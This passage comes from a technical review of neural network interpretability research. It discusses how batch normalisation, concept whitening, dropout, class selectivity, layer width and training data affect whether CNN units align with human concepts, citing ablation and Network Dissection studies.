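Bird's result suggests that activations usually line up with units because almost every network applies its nonlinear step one unit at a time, and batch normalisation does not change this. However, Bird lists normalisation among the other influences that might favour particular axes, and left it out of the experiments to isolate the effect of the nonlinear step. The experiments also used small, fully connected networks and simple images, so they are only indirect evidence about AlexNet.

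There is also a mathematical argument for fixed axes. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider two networks that solve the same task. Suppose a linear map, plus a constant, converts one network's values into the other's, both before the nonlinear step of some layer and before that of the next. They prove that each unit whose nonlinear step matters to the task must then match a single unit in the other network, up to a scale factor.

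The proof for ReLU uses the kink in a unit's output where its input crosses zero. A linear map cannot remove a kink, so the kinks of the two networks must coincide, which fixes the axes. A harder task makes a layer use more of its units, so it fixes more axes. A second version of the theorem allows the networks to match approximately.

After training, batch normalisation is a fixed scale and shift for each channel, so the argument should also cover networks that use it. This counts against the idea that batch normalisation leaves a layer's axes arbitrary. But the theorem is about axes that matter to the network's computation, and these need not match anything that people have labelled. A batch-normalised AlexNet could have fixed axes that correspond to fewer of the concepts in Broden.

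Yamins and Nayebi also extend the analysis to transformers. The theorem holds for the hidden units of the blocks that apply a nonlinear step to each unit, but not for the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output.

ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalisation, yet Zhou and colleagues found more unique detectors in them than in AlexNet. Both are deeper than AlexNet and have more units in their last convolutional layer, which could outweigh a loss caused by batch normalisation. The comparison shows that a network can have both batch normalisation and many detectors, but it does not refute the 2017 result. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found that deleting a single unit from a ResNet-18 usually did more damage to some particular class than deleting a random direction did.

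If batch normalisation merely rotates a layer that would otherwise be aligned, some rotation of the batch-normalised conv5 should restore the missing detectors. Researchers could test this by searching for that rotation on one half of Broden and counting detectors on the other half. If the search failed, the more likely explanation would be that the network had learned different features. Neither Bau and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report such a search, so the fall in detectors has better support than their explanation of it.

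### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed a replacement for batch normalisation that whitens a layer fully and then chooses the rotation on purpose. If $z$ is the vector of a layer's activations, $\mu$ its mean and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, the whitening step is

$$\psi(z) = W(z-\mu), \qquad W^TW = \Sigma^{-1}$$

Many matrices $W$ satisfy this condition, because rotating a whitened layer leaves it white. Concept whitening uses this freedom to assign concepts to axes. The user supplies a set of example pictures $X_j$ for each concept $j$, and the method looks for the rotation $Q$, with columns $q_1, q_2, \dots$, that gives the examples of each concept the highest average value on that concept's axis:

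$$\max_{Q}\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j} q_j^T\,\psi(z(x)) \qquad \text{subject to } Q^TQ = I$$

The constraint keeps the axes at right angles to one another. In a convolutional layer, the whitening step treats every location in every picture as a separate sample. To get one concept score per picture, the method divides each map into small regions, takes the highest value in each and averages these values.

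Training updates the network's weights on ordinary batches to improve classification, while $Q$ stays fixed. After every 20 batches, it holds the weights fixed and updates $Q$ using a batch of examples for each concept. Each update multiplies $Q$ by another rotation, so $Q$ always remains a rotation.

Chen, Bei and Rudin took their concept examples from MS COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have marked 80 kinds of everyday object. The main training pictures therefore needed no concept labels. In each test they took a network already trained on Places365, replaced one batch normalisation layer with concept whitening and trained for one more pass through the data. With three concepts at a time, the average accuracies were:

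| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

The largest loss in accuracy is 0.6 percentage points. The altered networks had one more pass of training than the originals, which may have hidden a small loss. Going from three concepts to nine in ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

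Concept whitening separated the chosen concepts. Chen, Bei and Rudin measured the cosine similarity between activation vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the 16th layer of a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation, pictures of different concepts had an average similarity of about 0.74. With concept whitening, it was 0.05. They also trained a standard network with an extra loss for classifying the concepts along separate axes, and the similarity stayed at about 0.74. A layer can therefore learn to tell concepts apart without representing them in perpendicular directions.

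An axis with an assigned name may still respond to something simpler. When the researchers applied the method to the second layer, the "airplane" axis responded most to white or grey objects on a blue background, and the "bed" axis to warm colours. The AUC for telling pictures of the concept from pictures of other things shows how much depth matters:

| Axis | AUC in layer 2 | AUC in layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
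| Airplane | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Bed | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Person | 0.76 | 0.97 |

The concept axes generally had a higher AUC than the best single unit for the same concept in a standard network. These layers were fully whitened, so whitening does not prevent axis alignment when something in training selects the right rotation. But the tests cover only concepts that the researchers chose in advance, so they do not show whether the layer as a whole has more unique detectors than it would with batch normalisation.

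Most axes in such a layer have no assigned concept. In the network for skin lesions, Chen, Bei and Rudin assigned concepts to two of the 512 axes, one for lesions at least 10 mm across and one for patients under 20. One of the other 510 axes mattered most to the diagnosis. Judging by the pictures that activated it most, it seemed to respond to the borders of lesions, which doctors also use to recognise melanoma, but the dataset had no labels for borders.

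A more serious problem is that an axis can carry information about concepts other than its own. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a small network to decide whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They replaced its last batch normalisation layer with concept whitening and assigned one axis to "is the number 1" and another to "is the number 2". The network passed the purity checks that Chen, Bei and Rudin had used, but Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict whether a digit was a 1, a 2 or a 3 from any single axis, including the axes assigned to other digits.

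An axis can respond most strongly to the right concept while later layers also use it for something else, for two reasons. First, the purity checks reduce each activation map to one number, but the next layer receives the whole map, which can contain much more information. Second, removing the correlation between two axes does not make them independent. If $x$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and $y = x^2$, the correlation between $x$ and $y$ is zero, yet $x$ determines $y$ completely.

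Full decorrelation may also be the wrong goal for concepts that occur together. Airplanes often appear against the sky, so the "airplane" and "sky" axes cannot both respond whenever their concepts are present and remain uncorrelated. Chen, Bei and Rudin suggest grouping related concepts and removing only the correlations between groups. The original method is still used, including outside image recognition. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies it to a network that classifies crystalline materials.

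## Class selectivity, dropout and what accuracy depends on

A unit can match a concept without the classifier using it. Researchers test whether a network's accuracy depends on a unit by ablation, which means fixing the unit's output at zero for every picture and measuring how much accuracy falls. Two groups did this in 2018 and seemed to disagree. Morcos and colleagues concluded that units specialised for one class matter no more than others, while Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that such units matter a great deal to a few classes.

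### How much a unit favours one class

To compute class selectivity, Morcos and colleagues average a unit's activation over all the test pictures of each class. The index is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the average for the class with the highest value and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average over all the other classes. ReLU removes negative values, so the index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one.

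Like the sky unit described earlier, a wheel unit can match its concept well without being very selective. Suppose four of ten classes have wheels, and the unit's average activation is 0.8 for each of those four and 0.05 for each of the other six. If one wheeled class is compared with the remaining nine classes, whose average is 0.3, the selectivity is (0.8 − 0.3)/(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.45.

The index also depends on the number of classes. Suppose a unit's average activation is 0.8 for classes with wheels and 0.05 for the rest. If 40 of 1,000 classes have wheels, the average over the other 999 falls to 0.08 and the selectivity rises to 0.82. If only one class had wheels, the selectivity would be only slightly higher, at 0.88. On a dataset like ImageNet, a unit that responds strongly to dozens of classes can therefore have a high selectivity.

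### Removing units from a trained network

Morcos and colleagues tested a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They removed one unit at a time and compared the resulting rise in test loss with the unit's selectivity.

For the digits, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the harm done by removing it was 0.095, so selectivity predicted almost nothing. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the others.

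A second experiment removed units cumulatively, in random order. Networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the true CIFAR-10 labels. The five with the smallest gap between their accuracy on training pictures and on new ones lost less accuracy from the removals than the five with the largest gap. A network that depends heavily on particular units therefore tends to generalise poorly, and Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful.

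CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalisation lost accuracy more slowly as units were removed than networks trained without it, and their units were much less class-selective. But each unit had higher mutual information with the class, meaning that knowing its activation reduced uncertainty about the class by more.

Selectivity and mutual information can move in opposite directions. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is fully active for one class and silent for the rest has a selectivity of 1 but provides only 0.47 bits of information, because it usually just rules out one class in ten. A unit that is fully active for five classes and silent for the other five has a selectivity of 0.38 but provides a full bit. Batch normalisation seems to favour the second kind of unit.

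That agrees only loosely with the loss of concept detectors under batch normalisation, because a unit that responds to five classes may be detecting a concept they share, such as wheels. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity only for classes and that selectivity for features might behave differently.

### Counting the losses class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the ablations on AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet and Places365, and measured accuracy separately for each class. One conv5 unit in the Places365 AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

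These numbers are compatible because overall accuracy is the average over 365 classes, so a loss of 23 points on one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. Even if removing a unit lowered accuracy on a single class by 50 points, overall accuracy would fall by 0.14 points, less than the 0.5 points it would fall if every class lost half a point. Ranking units by their effect on overall accuracy therefore favours units that slightly improve accuracy on every class.

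Removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half of the units in conv5, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points and also affected fountains and hot springs. Removing a wheel unit from the ImageNet network reduced accuracy most on three classes of objects in which wheels are an important part.

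Some of these losses could be chance, because each unit's figure is the largest of 365 class losses, and removing any unit will lower accuracy on a few classes. Places365 has 200 test pictures per class, so a 10-point loss means 20 fewer correct pictures. ImageNet has 50 per class, so each picture changes a class's accuracy by two points. But picking the largest loss inflates the figures for random directions in the same way, and removing those did less damage than removing units in both AlexNet and ResNet-18.

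Removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Concept alignment showed the same pattern more weakly, which makes sense if a concept such as "wheel" contributes to many classes. The total size of a unit's weights predicted both drops in accuracy.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues then tried to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when each unit was removed. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets and tested it on two others. Using only the units' concept alignment scores, it predicted the right class 38.7% of the time, and class selectivity worked about as well. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time. A unit's label is therefore a useful guide to what the network uses the unit for, though most of the predictions were wrong.

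Most classes depend on several units. Removing the five most important conv5 units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

The smaller class losses under batch normalisation appeared in all the convolutional layers, although the network was about as accurate as the one without it. The two groups do agree that batch normalisation spreads information about a class over more units.

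*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found a similar dependence on specialised units in a general-purpose audio model. It identified 26 neurons that responded specifically to classical music and jazz. Switching them off harmed the classification of music, while switching off random neurons had no effect. In a test on emotional speech, removing class-specific neurons lowered accuracy for anger and happiness but changed it little for the other emotions.

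### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what a finished network depends on, but another network might do the same job with less selective units. Ablating individual units can also miss the importance of those that have duplicates. If two units respond to beds, removing either one may do no harm, even though the network needs at least one of them. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a study by Amjad and colleagues in which selective units seemed unimportant when removed one at a time but useful when many were removed together.

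Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity during training. They added the average selectivity $\overline{S}$ to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L - \alpha\,\overline{S}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. They computed $\overline{S}$ by averaging over the units within each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units did not dominate. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective. For each setting they trained 20 networks from different starting weights.

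The results for a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures, were:

| $\alpha$ | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as ordinary training |
| +5 | Increased | About 25% |

Moderate penalties on selectivity improved accuracy by up to two points, and only penalties stronger than −3.5 reduced it below normal. Even the smallest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy. Penalties did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a ResNet-20 there could lose 60% of its selectivity with no loss of accuracy, and 95% with a loss of about two points. A VGG-16 could lose 80% with a loss of half a point.

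Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only rotated class information away from the units' own axes, as in the two-unit example with beds and lamps. They searched each layer for the most selective combinations of units. In all but the last two convolutional layers, even these combinations became less selective as the penalty grew, so rotation alone cannot explain the result. In those two layers, the most selective combinations stayed about equally selective at every penalty strength, so some class information there may have moved from single units to combinations.

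Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, applied the same penalty to all but the last of the four groups of layers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A strong penalty ($\alpha$ = −20) lowered the final accuracy considerably when applied from the start of training, but did almost no harm when it began after the first pass through the training images.

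In ordinary training, selectivity rose sharply during that first pass. Over the next few passes it fell again in the first three groups of layers but stayed high in the last. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the early selective units at first give the network a crude way to reach the right answer, and later remain even though they are no longer needed. They support this with evidence that early and late layers represent pictures in similar ways at first, which would let the late layers use class information from the early ones directly.

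The effect of ablation also depended on depth. When Ranadive and colleagues removed the most selective units first from the trained networks, accuracy fell more slowly than with random removal in the first three groups of layers, but faster in the last group. The network computes its class scores from the last group's output, so it is less surprising that selective units matter there.

Together, these experiments largely resolve the 2018 dispute. Zhou, Sun and colleagues showed that a trained network uses its specialised units, and Leavitt and Morcos showed that training can produce an equally good network whose units are much less specialised. Removing the bed unit from a finished classifier would make it worse at recognising bedrooms, even if training could have produced a classifier with no such unit.

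None of this shows whether accuracy depends on concept detectors. A penalty on class selectivity affects a unit that detects one breed of dog much more than a unit that detects fur, which many classes share. Leavitt and Morcos did not count concept detectors in their networks, so the units that became less selective may have detected the same concepts as before, more general ones or none.

### Dropout above a layer and dropout inside it

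Like batch normalisation, dropout can change how a network divides information among its units, but its effect depends on which layers use it. In the comparison of AlexNet variants, the baseline had dropout only in its first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. When Zhou and colleagues removed it, conv5 had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

Every conv5 unit stayed on while the baseline was training, so none needed a substitute. But dropout switched off half of the neurons that read from conv5 at each step. The remaining neurons had to recognise the scene on their own, and features that are informative by themselves, such as a bed, may help more with that than textures do. This is only a possible explanation, since Zhou and colleagues did not test any.

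The evidence for the effect is also weak, because it comes from one network without dropout, and that network was slightly less accurate. The rise in texture detectors is especially doubtful because Network Dissection's texture labels are unreliable.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues did the reverse experiment inside the layer. They kept the dropout in fc6 and fc7 and added channel dropout to conv5, which switched off a random half of its 256 units in each training batch. Compared with the baseline:

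- The number of interpretable units in conv5, according to Network Dissection, fell sharply.
- Removing any single conv5 unit did much less damage to the worst-affected class.
- Removing single units from conv4, the layer below, did more damage to the worst-affected class.
- Overall accuracy was two points lower.

Conv5 had more object detectors when dropout was applied above it, but far fewer interpretable units when dropout was applied inside it. The claim that dropout makes units more interpretable means little unless it specifies which layer dropout was applied to.

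The loss of accuracy makes the second result harder to interpret than the one for batch normalisation, where accuracy rose slightly. Some detectors may be missing because the classifier is worse. However, lower accuracy alone would not obviously make conv4 units more important to particular classes.

### Copies and mixtures

The usual explanation for these changes is redundancy. If only one conv5 unit carries the information that a picture contains a bed, a dropout rate of 50% deletes that information half the time. If three units carry it, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time, and with five units this falls to about 3%. Training therefore favours weights that store each useful feature in several units.

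This can also explain the change in conv4, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe as compensation. All the conv5 units that carry information about beds have to compute it from conv4, where no units are dropped during training. If they all rely on the same conv4 unit, removing that unit damages them all.

Morcos and colleagues trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, some on true labels and some on shuffled ones. Both kinds kept nearly all of their training accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate. Beyond it, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster. They argue that a memorising network can store just enough copies of the same information to withstand dropout, and still depend heavily on particular units once the copies are gone.

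But exact copies would not explain why conv5 had fewer interpretable units, because every copy still adds to the total. The fall suggests that the features became mixed. Mixing can provide more protection than copying, as a layer with four units and two features shows. Let $b$ be the strength of the bed feature and $l$ that of the lamp feature:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
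| Copies | $b$ | $b$ | $l$ | $l$ |
| Mixture | $b$ | $l$ | $b+l$ | $b+2l$ |

Suppose dropout deletes two of the four units, leaving one of six possible pairs. With copies, two of these pairs contain only one of the features, so the other is lost. With the mixture, any pair is enough to work out both $b$ and $l$. For example, if units 3 and 4 remain, their difference is $l$, and subtracting $l$ from unit 3 gives $b$. But two of the four units in the mixture no longer correspond to a single feature.

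The advantage depends on the layers that follow, which have to distinguish two kinds of zero. A unit's output can be zero because dropout deleted the unit or because the unit had nothing to respond to. Several further layers may distinguish these cases better than a single weighted sum can.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, develop the general version of this argument. They treat a network as a communication channel and dropout as noise that deletes a fraction $D$ of the units in each layer. If the layers can carry an amount of information $C$ without noise, and there are $N$ layers with dropout, the amount that gets through is roughly

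$$C(1-D)^N \;\text{ without redundancy,} \qquad C(1-D) \;\text{ with error correction.}$$

With three layers and a dropout rate of 50%, a network without error correction keeps 12.5% of its original capacity, because the losses multiply across layers. An error-correcting network keeps 50%, because it repairs the damage at each layer by spreading each feature over several units. This discourages a code with one feature per unit.

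To look for redundancy in real networks, Marshall and Kirchner trained networks to reconstruct pictures at different dropout rates and measured how the variance of a layer's activations was spread across directions in activation space. With more dropout, most of the variance lay in fewer directions, as expected if the networks stored information redundantly. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that dropout reduced the effective number of features in small networks by up to half, perhaps because redundant storage left less room for other features.

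This evidence supports redundancy but doesn't show whether features align with single units. The variances that Marshall and Kirchner measured are the eigenvalues of the layer's covariance matrix, which don't change when the axes are rotated. A layer with clean copies of features on single units would give the same result as a rotated layer in which every unit mixed several features.

### Studies that found more specialised units

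Dropout has increased specialisation in other experiments. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort artificial strings of 500 zeros and ones into ten classes. They counted a hidden unit as a local code only if its activations for one class did not overlap with its activations for the others. This criterion is much stricter than the selectivity index, which compares only averages.

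Without dropout, a network had 18 such units on average. The average was 16 at a dropout rate of 20%, 21 at 50%, 35 at 70% and 74 at 90%. Gale and colleagues trained at least 220 networks for each rate, so the large increases are unlikely to be due to chance. At the rates people normally use, the effect was small and its direction varied.

Their explanation also involves redundancy, but from copies rather than mixtures. At a dropout rate of 20%, a feature spread over the whole layer loses about a fifth of its units each time dropout is applied, whereas a feature on a single unit is intact 80% of the time. Duplicates can replace that unit when it is dropped. At high dropout rates there were many more local codes than classes, so several units must have specialised in the same class.

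It is doubtful whether this applies to image classifiers. The strings in each class shared a block of ones, which gave the networks an easy feature to detect. The networks also had to produce a pattern of 50 output values for each class. When Gale and colleagues gave each class its own output unit, as image classifiers do, very few local codes appeared.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) ran a more relevant test in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They trained several architectures on a small subset of ImageNet, with and without 40% dropout, and examined the layer just before the class scores. For each unit, they took the 50 test pictures that activated it most and used DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, to measure how similar the pictures were. Clarity is high if a unit's pictures resemble one another, and redundancy is high if different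 units have similar sets of pictures.

| Network | Clarity without dropout | Clarity with dropout | Redundancy without dropout | Redundancy with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 41.8% | 47.1% | 81.6% | 85.1% |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.5% | 39.6% | 79.1% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 45.0% | 44.0% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 47.1% | 47.9% | 88.9% | 89.6% |

Dreyer and colleagues found that dropout made units in both versions of VGG-13 clearer, more redundant and more class-specific. One unit in the network without dropout responded to both flamingo feathers and sunsets, while the most similar unit in the network with dropout responded only to the feathers. Dropout hardly changed the units in the ResNets.

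The rise in redundancy agrees with the other studies, but the rise in clarity seems to conflict with the loss of interpretable units that Zhou, Sun and colleagues found. The two measures differ because clarity depends only on a unit's top pictures and doesn't require a labelled concept. A VGG unit that specialised in one class could therefore become clearer without better matching any concept in Broden.

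The position of the layer may matter more. Gale and colleagues and Dreyer and colleagues both examined the last layer before the output, where a single set of weights produces the network's final answer. Those weights can add up several copies of a class-specific unit, but they cannot adapt to which units are missing. AlexNet's conv5 layer is followed by three fully connected layers, which could do more to separate a mixture. If so, dropout would favour copies at the end of a network and mixtures in earlier layers. These studies cannot confirm this, because they also differ in architecture, data and dropout rate.

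VGG-13 had lower clarity with batch normalisation than without it, whether the network was trained without dropout (35.5% against 41.8%) or with dropout (39.6% against 47.1%). This is consistent with the loss of concept detectors in the 2017 AlexNet, and it comes from a newer architecture and a measure that does not depend on Broden's labels. The results for polysemanticity were mixed. On Dreyer and colleagues' measure of how far a unit's top pictures fall into separate groups, the network with batch normalisation scored slightly higher without dropout (84.7% against 83.3%) but lower with dropout (78.4% against 83.7%).

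## Width, training data and length of training

Dropout, batch normalisation and penalties on selectivity change how a network divides information among a fixed number of units. But a layer might match few concepts because it has too few units, or because the network can do its task without telling more things apart. If units are scarce, widening the layer should add concepts even with the same training pictures. Changing the training data at a fixed width should change the number of concepts if the task sets the limit.

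### Tripling the width of AlexNet

Zhou and colleagues trained two wide versions of AlexNet on Places365. The first had 768 units in conv5 instead of 256. The second also had three times the usual number of units in conv2, conv3 and conv4. Compared with a standard AlexNet, the first was about half a percentage point less accurate and the second about half a point more accurate. Both had many more unique detectors in conv5, and the second had more in its other layers too. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

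The first increase may not come entirely from width, because both wide networks also lack AlexNet's fully connected layers and the dropout in them. The comparison includes no 256-unit network without those layers, so it does not separate the effect of width from the effect of removing them.

A larger layer also has more chances to match a concept, whatever it has learned. Size alone is not enough, because the rotated conv5 layer kept all 256 units but lost 80% of its unique detectors. Still, extra units can raise the count even if width has no effect on what a network can learn. Suppose that training can produce detectors for 100 concepts, that 60% of units become detectors, and that each detector is equally likely to match any of the 100. With $n$ detectors, the expected number of unique detectors is

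$$100\,(1 - 0.99^{\,n})$$

| Units in the layer | Total detectors | Expected unique detectors | Unique detectors per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 154 | 79 | 31% |
| 768 | 461 | 99 | 13% |
| 2,048 | 1,229 | 100 | 5% |

In this invented layer, as in AlexNet, the number of unique detectors rises clearly up to 768 units and hardly at all afterwards. The ratio of unique detectors to units falls throughout, although the wider layers cover more concepts. In the real experiment, the ratio must also have fallen beyond 768 units. If the number of unique detectors stayed the same, the ratio at 2,048 units would be 38% of its value at 768. Wide layers therefore score better on the unique count, while narrow layers score better on the ratio because every duplicate lowers it.

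Neither bias accounts for the levelling off. Having too few units may limit how many concepts AlexNet detects at 256 units, but it no longer seems to at 768. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts may not help it to classify scenes. The levelling off could also be due to Broden's limited list of concepts, since a unit that detects something outside the list isn't counted.

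### What the extra units do

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, studied why wide networks do not overfit more than narrow ones. They trained networks at widths from a quarter to four times the normal one and counted two kinds of unit that a network could do without:

- A prunable unit is one whose removal hardly changes the network's answers. Casper and colleagues switched off random sets of units and estimated how many they could remove before 20% of the answers on test pictures changed.
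- A redundant unit is one whose activations are a weighted sum of those of other units in its layer. They counted how many directions accounted for 95% of the variance in the layer's activations, and treated the surplus units as redundant.

Pruning a redundant unit can still change a network's output substantially. Suppose two units are exact copies, and their weights into a unit in the next layer are 51 and −49. Together they act like a single unit with a weight of 2, but removing one of them leaves a weight of either −49 or 51.

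In nearly every comparison, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both. Dropout and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had only modest effects on this trend. The random starting weights influenced which of the two kinds became more common. Wider AlexNets also had more redundant units when trained on shuffled labels, so redundant units are not a sign that a network has learned something general.

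This fits the small gain in concepts beyond 768 units, but some of the extra units can still be useful. If 10 of 100 units are redundant and doubling the layer raises that to 25 of 200, the number of non-redundant units still rises from 90 to 175. A redundant unit can also be the only detector of its concept. For example, a bed unit counts as redundant if its values equal the difference between those of two mixed units, even if no other unit in the layer responds only to beds.

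Casper and colleagues also tested whether width makes units harder to interpret. They made feature visualisations for narrow and wide versions of ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, and measured how much neighbouring pixels differed, on the assumption that smoother images are easier to understand. Smoothness differed between the narrow and wide networks in some layers, but neither width consistently produced smoother images. This is weak evidence either way, because a smooth image may not show a recognisable concept.

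In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer and colleagues found more redundancy in wide networks such as ResNet-101 and more polysemantic units in narrow ones such as ResNet-18, although these two networks also differ in depth. In the ResNet-152 networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the number of detectors for an object had almost no correlation (0.08) with their quality, measured by average IoU.

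### Scenes, objects and tasks without labels

Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks of the same architecture trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to scenes being made up of objects. A network can recognise a bedroom by its bed and lamp, so it benefits from having a detector for each.

Part of the difference may come from the list of concepts. ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, but if the list contains no breeds, a unit that responds to one breed can only receive the label "dog". Dreyer and colleagues labelled the 2,048 units in the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using a list with a single entry for dogs. That entry matched 146 units, and the next most common label, "insect", matched 34. The dog units may distinguish dozens of breeds, yet they would add only one to the number of unique detectors.

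In self-supervised training, a network learns without human labels by solving a puzzle generated automatically from pictures or video, such as putting shuffled pieces of a picture back in order. Zhou and colleagues examined 12 self-supervised networks, nearly all based on AlexNet. Most had many texture detectors and few object detectors, although in conv5 Network Dissection's texture labels are less reliable than its other labels. Some networks had object detectors that suited their task. For example, a network that predicted the sound accompanying a picture had some detectors for people and cars, which are common sources of sound.

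A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors. It never received any colour as input, so it could not have detected colours even if doing so would have helped. Zhou and colleagues cite the lack of colour detectors as a sign that units represent the concepts a task requires, but it reveals little about the effect of the task because the input already limited what the units could detect.

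Object detectors can form without class labels. Zhou and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch as part of a system that writes captions for photographs, and many object detectors appeared in its last convolutional layer. Captions name objects, so they provide much of the same information as labels.

Dreyer and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the task. They trained networks on a small subset of ImageNet, either to tell animals from objects or to distinguish all 26 classes. They measured clarity (how similar the pictures that most activate a unit are to each other) and redundancy (how similar units are to each other).

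| Network | Clarity, 2 classes | Clarity, 26 classes | Redundancy, 2 classes | Redundancy, 26 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 37.4% | 44.3% | 95.0% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 29.8% | 44.3% | 93.8% | 88.3% |
| VGG-13 | 35.1% | 42.2% | 82.2% | 81.5% |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 33.5% | 35.0% | 83.8% | 78.9% |

Units in all four networks became clearer and less alike when there were more classes to distinguish, even though the number of units stayed the same. This supports the idea that the task limits how many different things a layer separates. However, polysemanticity also rose in three of the four.

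### The ranking of architectures

Zhou and colleagues ranked five architectures by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They concluded that deeper networks seem to be more interpretable. Within each network, later layers had more detectors for objects and scenes.

The networks differ in depth, width and the use of batch normalisation, so the ranking cannot show which of these is responsible for the order. Neither width nor depth alone explains it, because VGG had more unique detectors than GoogLeNet despite being shallower (16 layers) and having fewer units in its last convolutional layer (512 against 1,024). Separating these influences would require changing one at a time, as in the experiments with wide AlexNets.

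### When detectors appear

Zhou and colleagues applied Network Dissection to an AlexNet at intervals during its training on Places205 to see when its units started detecting concepts. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 batches of 256 pictures, or roughly one pass through the training data. Some units developed earlier, including one that detected snowy mountains after 2,446 batches, a quarter of the way through the first pass.

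Some conv5 units changed what they detected during training. Two units that first detected roads ended up detecting cars and airplanes, which often appear on roads and runways. But conv5 units did not generally start as texture or material detectors and later become object detectors.

Ranadive and colleagues found that class selectivity rises early in training. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) examined a version of CLIP trained so that few of its features are active at once. Recognisable concepts were present after the first pass through the data, 1% of the way through training, but some features later changed completely.

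*FastCAV* (2025) tracked concepts in a ResNet-50 by looking for a direction in activation space that separated pictures of a concept from other pictures. These directions became more accurate during training, and their accuracy jumped when the learning rate fell to a tenth of its previous value. This method shows when a layer contains information about a concept, which can happen without any single unit matching that concept.

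Much longer training has less consistent effects. Dreyer and colleagues trained networks on their small subset of ImageNet for up to 400 passes:

- In a ResNet-34, clarity fell from 45.7% after about 40 passes to 43.3% at the end, and redundancy fell from 85.3% to 82.4%.
- In a VGG-13, clarity barely changed, rising from 42.2% to 42.7%.

Dreyer and colleagues found the opposite for clarity on the full ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 with more extensive training had clearer units than the original version. The original had a unit for mop-like textures that helped it recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. The more extensively trained network had a separate unit for the dog. Its training also differed in other ways, such as stronger alterations to the training pictures, so the extra passes through the data may not be the cause. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the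 networks trained on the small subset may have overfitted.

### Fine-tuning on different pictures

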